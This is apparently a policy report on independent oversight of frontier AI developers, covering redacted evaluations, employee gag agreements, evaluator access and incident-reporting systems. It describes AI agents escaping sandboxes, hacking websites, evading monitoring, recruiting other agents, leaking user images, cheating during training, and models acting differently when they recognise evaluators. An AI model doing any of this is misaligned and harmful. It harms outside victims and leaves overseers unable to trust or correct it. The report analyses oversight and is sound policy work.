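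Some of the other cuts seem trivial. OpenAI removed some figures about the size of the transcripts, and METR replaced part of one agent's name with "[big]". An outsider can't easily see how an agent's name could be valuable intellectual property, though it may have hinted at something about the test or the model. If a developer redacts too many such details, readers can stop noticing the redaction marks.

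METR's redaction statement covers removals but not the changes it made to structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. METR could publish a list of the changes it made at OpenAI's request, as some scientific journals publish referees' comments alongside a paper. It would need OpenAI's permission if the comments were confidential. Publishing only the number of requests it accepted and rejected would reveal no secrets and would still be useful.

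### The October negotiations

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the companies' private talks who said that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

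To protect trade secrets, the two sides discussed the ban on evaluators working at two developers at once and having company employees watch them work. This supervision might prevent theft, but it would also make it much harder for evaluators to talk frankly with worried staff.

Another person told Reuters that the information developers most want to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. A promise not to interfere with findings does little to settle those arguments, because both sides can be sincere when the developer calls the removed material a trade secret and the evaluator calls it a finding.

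The talks seem to have moved quickly. Stan, summarising the Reuters story, writes that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October. By 8 October, one of the two people said, Anthropic's discussions with some reviewers appeared to have moved on. A week later, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR that lets Anthropic demand redactions only for certain sensitive findings. This account of the shift relies on one anonymous source, who may have had an interest in the outcome.

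Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. This is defensible, because a new firm may misread a test or reveal a dangerous detail by accident. But new firms are also the least able to refuse such a term, and Anthropic could address the risk of mistakes by commenting on a draft. If it keeps the approval right, each report should state that the right applied.

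OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and reviewers could say when it had made large cuts. In the ranking above, this is redaction with a flag. But the size of a cut is a poor test for whether to flag it, since one deleted sentence can contain the most important finding.

Stan also describes a contract, seen by Reuters, which apparently states that developers already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without consent. That would be very generous, and it does not match the terms METR has disclosed for its work at OpenAI or Anthropic. It would be unwise to treat the clause as normal practice until someone publishes it.

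### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research began before the new arrangement, when Anthropic had broader redaction rights. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says it could not clearly describe some of the cuts without revealing what had been removed.

Brinsa (2026) wrote in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR controlled the conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. METR said that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

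The evidence that remained public is weaker than METR's conclusion. METR's main public analysis combines Anthropic's scores on many tests, including scores for unreleased models. It suggests that the models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. But Brinsa notes that the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how test difficulty varies, and METR thought most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Most of METR's team still concluded that the true figure was probably around two, partly because of material that the public can't see.

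*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Readers need that analysis to judge whether AI R&D is likely to keep accelerating. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting a report at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena the unredacted report.

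The worked example makes this sort of report look more reliable than it is because it assumes that investigators never raise false alarms. If they raised one in 10% of the cases where nothing was wrong, the chance of a serious problem after an alarming report would be 77%, not 100%. Outsiders could find many of the mistakes if they had the evidence. Without it, they have to decide how far to trust METR, and people who already distrust METR have no reason to change their minds.

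Even so, METR used its access to correct the public record. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

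The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. METR could say so only because it had read both versions and Anthropic let it publish the private figures. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing this, since it could have removed the figures as non-public information.

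Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the basis for the redactions. On 4 December White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information because that information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

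The reason is plausible, because if faster AI research is dangerous, a detailed account of how one company achieved it could make the danger worse. But withholding the details also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the deleted material would help a competitor. The refusal to Byrne's committee is harder to defend than the public redactions, because a parliamentary committee could read sensitive papers in private. Anthropic could have offered a supervised reading, or asked a second evaluator with no commercial interest to check the redactions.

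In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had argued in September that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can keep working papers private partly because accountants broadly agree on what an audit involves. When an AI evaluator publishes a conclusion without the evidence, readers may not know what sort of reasoning produced it, and other evaluators can't learn from it.

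### Agreements that silence employees

Contracts with individuals can hide a problem before any investigation begins. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, describes how OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign exceptionally broad exit agreements. The agreements permanently barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned.

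When Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance and safety researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign its exit agreement, which included a non-disparagement clause. He expected to lose shares that news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. After he said so publicly and Vox obtained details of the agreements, OpenAI promised not to take anyone's shares. It also dropped the clause from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. By one estimate, more than 500 people may have signed the agreement.

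Until then, outsiders could easily have taken former employees' silence as a sign that they had no complaints. Former employees were banned from mentioning the agreement, so the public did not know to discount their silence. Kokotajlo's refusal revealed the rule as well as his own opinion.

Ordinary confidentiality duties remain. Kokotajlo said he was still bound by an agreement he signed when he joined OpenAI. AIWI reports that Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements in 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones. In a January 2026 index of AI companies' safety practices, only Anthropic got full marks for explicitly stating that its confidentiality agreements can't prevent staff from reporting safety concerns. OpenAI and Google scored seven out of ten, and Meta and xAI scored zero.

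California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish or silence employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain managers. It also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Its protection does not cover reports to journalists. It also covers only a developer's own employees, so an embedded evaluator employed by METR or Apollo would probably not qualify.

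A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. According to AIWI, it would make restrictive non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against people who report AI dangers in good faith, let them take retaliation claims to open court instead of private arbitration, and entitle them to double back pay. Congress was still considering the bill in mid-2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first.

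### Research without an invitation

Researchers who have never signed a contract with a developer can still face restrictions, because anyone who uses a commercial AI model accepts terms of service. These terms commonly forbid attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A safety researcher may have to make such attempts to test the safeguards, and the company can respond by closing the researcher's account or, in principle, suing.

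In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who acted in good faith and followed accepted rules for disclosing weaknesses, and not to suspend their accounts. To protect accounts, developers might let universities or another trusted body vouch for researchers in advance. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also by Longpre and colleagues, added a standard form for reporting flaws and a way to send each report to every developer whose models might have the same flaw.

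Developers reasonably object that a criminal can pretend to be a researcher. Approving researchers in advance would prevent much of this, but it would also restore some of the developer's power to choose who investigates. Having an outside body approve researchers could limit that power.

A safe harbour would help outsiders check what developers publish about models that anyone can use. With one, researchers could have tested GPT-5.6 Sol after the Hugging Face attack for the same tendency to cheat, without fear of losing their accounts. But they still could not have tested the unreleased model that most of the agents ran on, or read any of OpenAI's transcripts. The researchers who found AI agents' messages on a German wiki needed no safe harbour, because the agents had left them on a public website.

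## What outside access costs in secrets, staff and willingness to disclose

Outside investigators can read the transcripts of OpenAI's unreleased models only if OpenAI lets them, and giving them access has drawbacks. An investigator might carry secrets to a competitor. There may also be too few investigators to make good use of the access, and a company that expects an investigation might keep quiet about its next incident. All three objections have some merit, even though developers have selfish reasons to raise them.

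### What an investigator could leak

An AI company's secrets lose their value at different speeds. A stolen password is useless once the company changes it, and a software flaw is harmless once someone fixes it. A training method, meaning the data, tasks and rewards that made a model good at something, might keep a company months ahead of a competitor, and an investigator could memorize the main idea. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are probably the most valuable secret, because anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. But an investigator can test the model on the developer's computers, so they don't need a copy of the weights.

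Training methods are the hardest secret to handle because they are often also the evidence. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for cheating. To check this, an investigator would need to see the tasks, the grading software and the behaviour that earned rewards, all of which a competitor would also like to see. Security details are risky to publish. An explanation of how OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents' messages would help other developers fix their own, but it could also help a hacker, or a later model trained on the report, avoid detection.

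Reuters reported no actual leak, but people do move between developers and evaluators in both directions.

### Safeguards that also weaken independence

The least controversial safeguard is to have evaluators work on the developer's premises and computers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot starting in December 2026. OpenAI provides the devices and workspace, and approves each team member after checking for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These precautions are ordinary, but they may let a developer see what evaluators search for and reject the team member it finds most awkward. Transluce will at least publish its requests for extra access and OpenAI's responses. An anonymised list of rejected team members would also be useful.

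Sharing an office with a company's staff can also make auditors less willing to criticise them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo worries that auditors who go to staff drinks on Friday nights will find it hard to criticise people who have nearly become friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. Auditors who kept away from staff to stay independent would therefore lose the access they need most.

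Company observers would do more damage because employees would be less frank in front of a colleague. Observers would also protect secrets only partly, since they can stop an evaluator from photographing a screen but not from remembering an idea.

On 9 October, OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave few details. Outsiders can't tell who is right, since OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't discuss. Either way, employees who read both accounts will probably say less to the next evaluator.

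American patent courts have a better rule for observers. When a company has to show its source code to a competitor's experts, courts often put the code on a computer with no internet connection in a locked room. A model order used by federal judges in northern California lets the owner watch the experts, but only to make sure they don't copy anything. An AI developer could accept the same limit and keep its observers out of interviews.

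A secure room of this kind suits a few thousand lines of code better than 1,300 agent transcripts. METR needed AI analysts to get through OpenAI's material, so a room with only a screen would have been nearly useless. The room would need computing power, and investigators would need to bring their own software, because otherwise they could find only what the developer's tools were built to find. OpenAI will let Transluce use some of Transluce's own tools.

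Banning evaluators from serving two developers at once would make each evaluator more dependent on its one client and prevent comparisons between developers. An investigator who has seen how two companies monitor their agents can more easily tell when one of them is careless. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the developers have evidently not applied such a ban to whole organisations. They could still apply it to individual staff, which would be much easier to justify.

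Accounting firms routinely work for competing companies. In 2024 Ernst & Young audited Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta. Such firms use separate teams for competing clients, and professional rules forbid accountants to reveal a client's confidential information without consent, with exceptions for court orders and inspections. Accountants who break these rules can lose their licences, but AI evaluators work under contracts and don't have licences.

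The accountants' rules sometimes fail. In 2019 KPMG, another large accounting firm, agreed to pay $50 million, partly because its staff had obtained secret lists of the audits that the US oversight board planned to inspect. Some of the information came from a former board employee whom KPMG had hired, so a ban on working for two organisations at once would not have prevented that leak. The patent courts' order deals with job changes more directly, by barring experts who have seen the most sensitive technical material from helping to write related patents until two years after the case ends. A similar rule could bar an evaluator from designing training methods for a competitor for a year or so, while still allowing them to evaluate that competitor.

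### How nuclear inspectors handle secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, has used versions of most of these safeguards for decades. A government can have its officials accompany inspectors, provided they don't delay or obstruct them. It can ask inspectors to study sensitive designs on site so that no copies go to the agency's headquarters. It can reject individual inspectors, but if it does so repeatedly, the agency's head can take the matter to the board. Under a later agreement that most countries have accepted, a government can also restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still reach a credible conclusion.

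Transluce's terms look similar to the IAEA's, but they differ in how disagreements are handled. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to anyone outside OpenAI. The IAEA, by contrast, can report a government to the United Nations Security Council.

The nuclear inspection system is a poor model for informing the public. The IAEA usually publishes its conclusion about a country but little of the evidence behind it. Governments accept this partly because inspectors use agreed methods to measure uranium and plutonium. Cotra doubts that AI evaluators have anything comparable.

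Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and this term does more to hide risks than any of the safeguards above. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on such a model, so an investigation under this rule would have had to leave them out of its public report. The safety committee will get the unredacted findings, which is better than nothing. But the developer decides how long a model stays internal, so the restriction could last indefinitely. A fixed delay, such as six months, would protect most of the commercial value and still let the public learn what happened.

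### Too few evaluators

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understand. By that standard, every current audit team is too small. Six people from METR work at Anthropic, and six from Apollo work at OpenAI.

The shortage of qualified people also makes personal ties harder to avoid. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. If the field had thousands of qualified people, an investigator with such a tie could step aside and let someone else take over.

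Developers cause part of the shortage. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers got days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Researchers often shared one connection to the model and quickly reached its usage cap. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said these limits exist because developers give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". Developers can't fairly complain that evaluators are slow while limiting their time and their use of the model.

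Narrow access also wastes the limited staff available. In early December, Apollo complained about the scope of its four-month pilot with OpenAI, which was supposed to cover training, testing and internal use. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Apollo is right, its team may not be able to tell whether the models can work against people or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

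Some tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require his team to buy details of unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

### Whether the science is ready

Even a large team with full access would be working with immature methods, which *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) presents as one of the main doubts about outside evaluators. Cotra, who has done such evaluations, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the tests.

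Models may also behave differently depending on who is asking. Krywko describes an August experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who they seemed to be working for. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person seemed to be an employee of an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that newer models no longer do this and that the field doesn't know how to solve the problem.

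These problems matter less for investigating an incident than for predicting one. Certifying a model as safe means making a claim about situations it has not yet met, whereas an investigator asks what it did on particular days, and the transcripts and server logs already exist. METR could establish who sent which message without any theory of how AI systems might escape control. The weak science matters more when investigators ask why the agents acted as they did, because the best method is to rerun the model under altered conditions, and the model may recognise that it is being studied.

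Investigators also have to examine the right stage of a model's development. Evaluators have often tested only the finished version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it would like more embedded work. The facts still support the argument, since OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved.

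### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Agents had set up message boards, escaped from sandboxes, hijacked websites and tried to get around monitoring. Mills's unnamed sources said the total could grow much larger.

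The number sounds worse than it is. It includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies. Some happened in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, but Anthropic had made the task impossible to complete any other way. Developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, so a low rate can produce thousands of cases. Still, many of the incidents were not yet public, and some happened in the real world.

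Nobody could investigate all 20,000 incidents the way METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. Three people spent six days each at OpenAI, a total of 18 working days, not counting the time they spent writing. At that rate, the work would take more than 1,600 people a year, and the computing would cost $8 billion, at $400,000 per incident. Most incidents would need far less work than a break-in by hundreds of agents, but even a hundredth of that effort would take 16 people a year, which is more people than METR and Apollo have placed inside the two companies.

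Other investigators ration their effort too. The National Transportation Safety Board handles well over a thousand aviation cases a year, so it sends a full team to only a few crashes and deals with many small ones without visiting the site.

AI incidents would need a similar system. The first step is to group cases with the same cause, since one faulty test can produce thousands of nearly identical transcripts. AI can do much of this sorting, as it did for Anthropic. But Anthropic's first search missed one of its four break-ins, so somebody else needs to check the sorting.

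Some kinds of incident should automatically get a full investigation. These obviously include incidents that harm an outsider, and could also include those in which agents break into systems outside their test, tamper with their own records or recruit other agents. The rule on recruitment would have triggered an investigation of OpenAI's agents in May, before they had harmed anyone.

Outsiders could examine a random sample of the remaining cases. Suppose a developer labels 20,000 incidents as minor, and outsiders examine 300 of them at random and find nothing serious. They could then be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the whole group is serious. That still leaves room for up to 200 serious incidents, so random sampling is much better at catching a developer that routinely mislabels its incidents than at finding one disaster. Steinhardt raises a related doubt, saying that sampling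 AI interactions for people to review does not help anyone anticipate new problems. Investigators would therefore need both random sampling and the automatic triggers.

It also matters who applies the rules. In September, OpenAI published a voluntary plan for reporting incidents, under which outside auditors would help with the more complex cases. If OpenAI decides which cases are complex, it will again set the scope of outside investigations, case by case. Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety group SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies are doing is good but depends only on their goodwill.

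### Does scrutiny punish candour?

Companies may stop volunteering information if every admission leads to a subpoena. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's business school, thinks policy should mainly aim to get companies to disclose problems quickly and fix them together. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz), he warns that the worst outcome would be companies hiding weaknesses for fear that reporting them would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. OpenAI and Anthropic could say that admissions are already leading to legal demands. Both disclosed several incidents in the summer, and both received long demands for documents from the Federal Trade Commission in October.

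The opposite argument is that companies disclose only when silence would cost them more. If admitting an incident costs a developer $10 million in lost business and legal fees, and having somebody else reveal it later costs $50 million, the developer saves money by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. An investigation that costs the developer another $10 million, however the incident comes to light, raises those totals to $20 million and $60 million. Staying silent then saves money whenever the chance of exposure is below 33%, so Laseter is right that scrutiny can make silence more attractive.

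But a government can change the other numbers too. In this invented example, an extra $40 million penalty for concealment would bring the threshold back down to 20%. Random checks and protection for whistleblowers would raise the chance of exposure. Chris Parker, a colleague of Laseter's, similarly argues that product recalls work best when companies have a reason to report a defect and face real consequences if they don't act on it.

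The disclosures that followed OpenAI's admission in July fit both arguments. Anthropic showed candour by looking for and publishing break-ins that no victim had reported, though no American law clearly required it to. The UK's AI Security Institute published an embarrassing incident of its own in August, and OpenAI identified six more in September. Punishing OpenAI severely in July might have discouraged some of these reports.

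However, OpenAI made its first admission only after Hugging Face had published an account of the attack and traced some of the activity to one of OpenAI's servers, when it could no longer realistically keep quiet. Anthropic had more choice, but several developers had used Irregular's faulty test, and any of them might have revealed the problem first. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, made the messages on the German wiki public. Mills writes that by late September both OpenAI and outside researchers were disclosing further cases. In one, OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, and in another they had breached an Australian government website.

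A third explanation for the silence before July is that developers didn't know about the incidents. Anthropic did not report its January break-in for months because the company had not discovered it. Lighter punishment or a stronger duty to report would have helped only if it had also made the company search. To tell the explanations apart, we would need to see what developers disclose in a year when no victim has come forward and no journalist is asking, and there has not yet been such a year.

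### How aviation protects people who report

Aviation keeps reports of mistakes separate from investigations of disasters. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

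The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports. After a pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, NASA's analysts may call with questions. They then return the part of the form with the person's name and remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If the danger is urgent, they alert whoever can fix it.

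The FAA can't punish people based on the safety reports they send to NASA. If it learns of an unintentional mistake some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA passes on reports of those with the names attached, and the National Transportation Safety Board can still use its legal powers to investigate a crash.

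NASA has received more than two million reports through the system and says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who sent one. It is harder to show that the reports prevent crashes, because while flying has become much safer since 1976, aircraft have also gained better engines and systems that warn pilots about mountains and other planes. NASA cautions that the number of reports does not show how often a given problem occurs, because people choose what to send.

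Denmark provides clearer evidence that protection changes what people report. In 2001 it made reports by pilots and air traffic controllers confidential, protected those who reported from punishment, and made failing to report an offence. Its air traffic control service received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. The increase is too large to dismiss, but it came from combining these protections with a penalty for not reporting, and more reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

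An AI version of NASA's aviation reporting system could take reports from developers' employees and from evaluators working inside the companies. An engineer who had seen OpenAI's agents posting messages in May could have reported the activity without going to a journalist or risking a dispute over sensitive information. A body with no power to punish developers would collect the reports, as NASA does, and pass serious incidents to investigators who could demand evidence.

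Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly similar routes, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. A description of agents sharing notes on a package server might therefore identify both the company and the team. The body collecting the reports might have to publish summaries that combined several of them, or delay publication until other companies had seen the same problem.

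Giving the same protection to whole companies would be riskier. The FAA also has a programme that spares airlines fines for problems they disclose and fix. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used it to report that 46 of its planes had missed required checks for cracks. An FAA supervisor let the planes keep carrying passengers before the airline had checked them, and several turned out to have cracks. The public found out because two FAA inspectors spoke up, and Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million.
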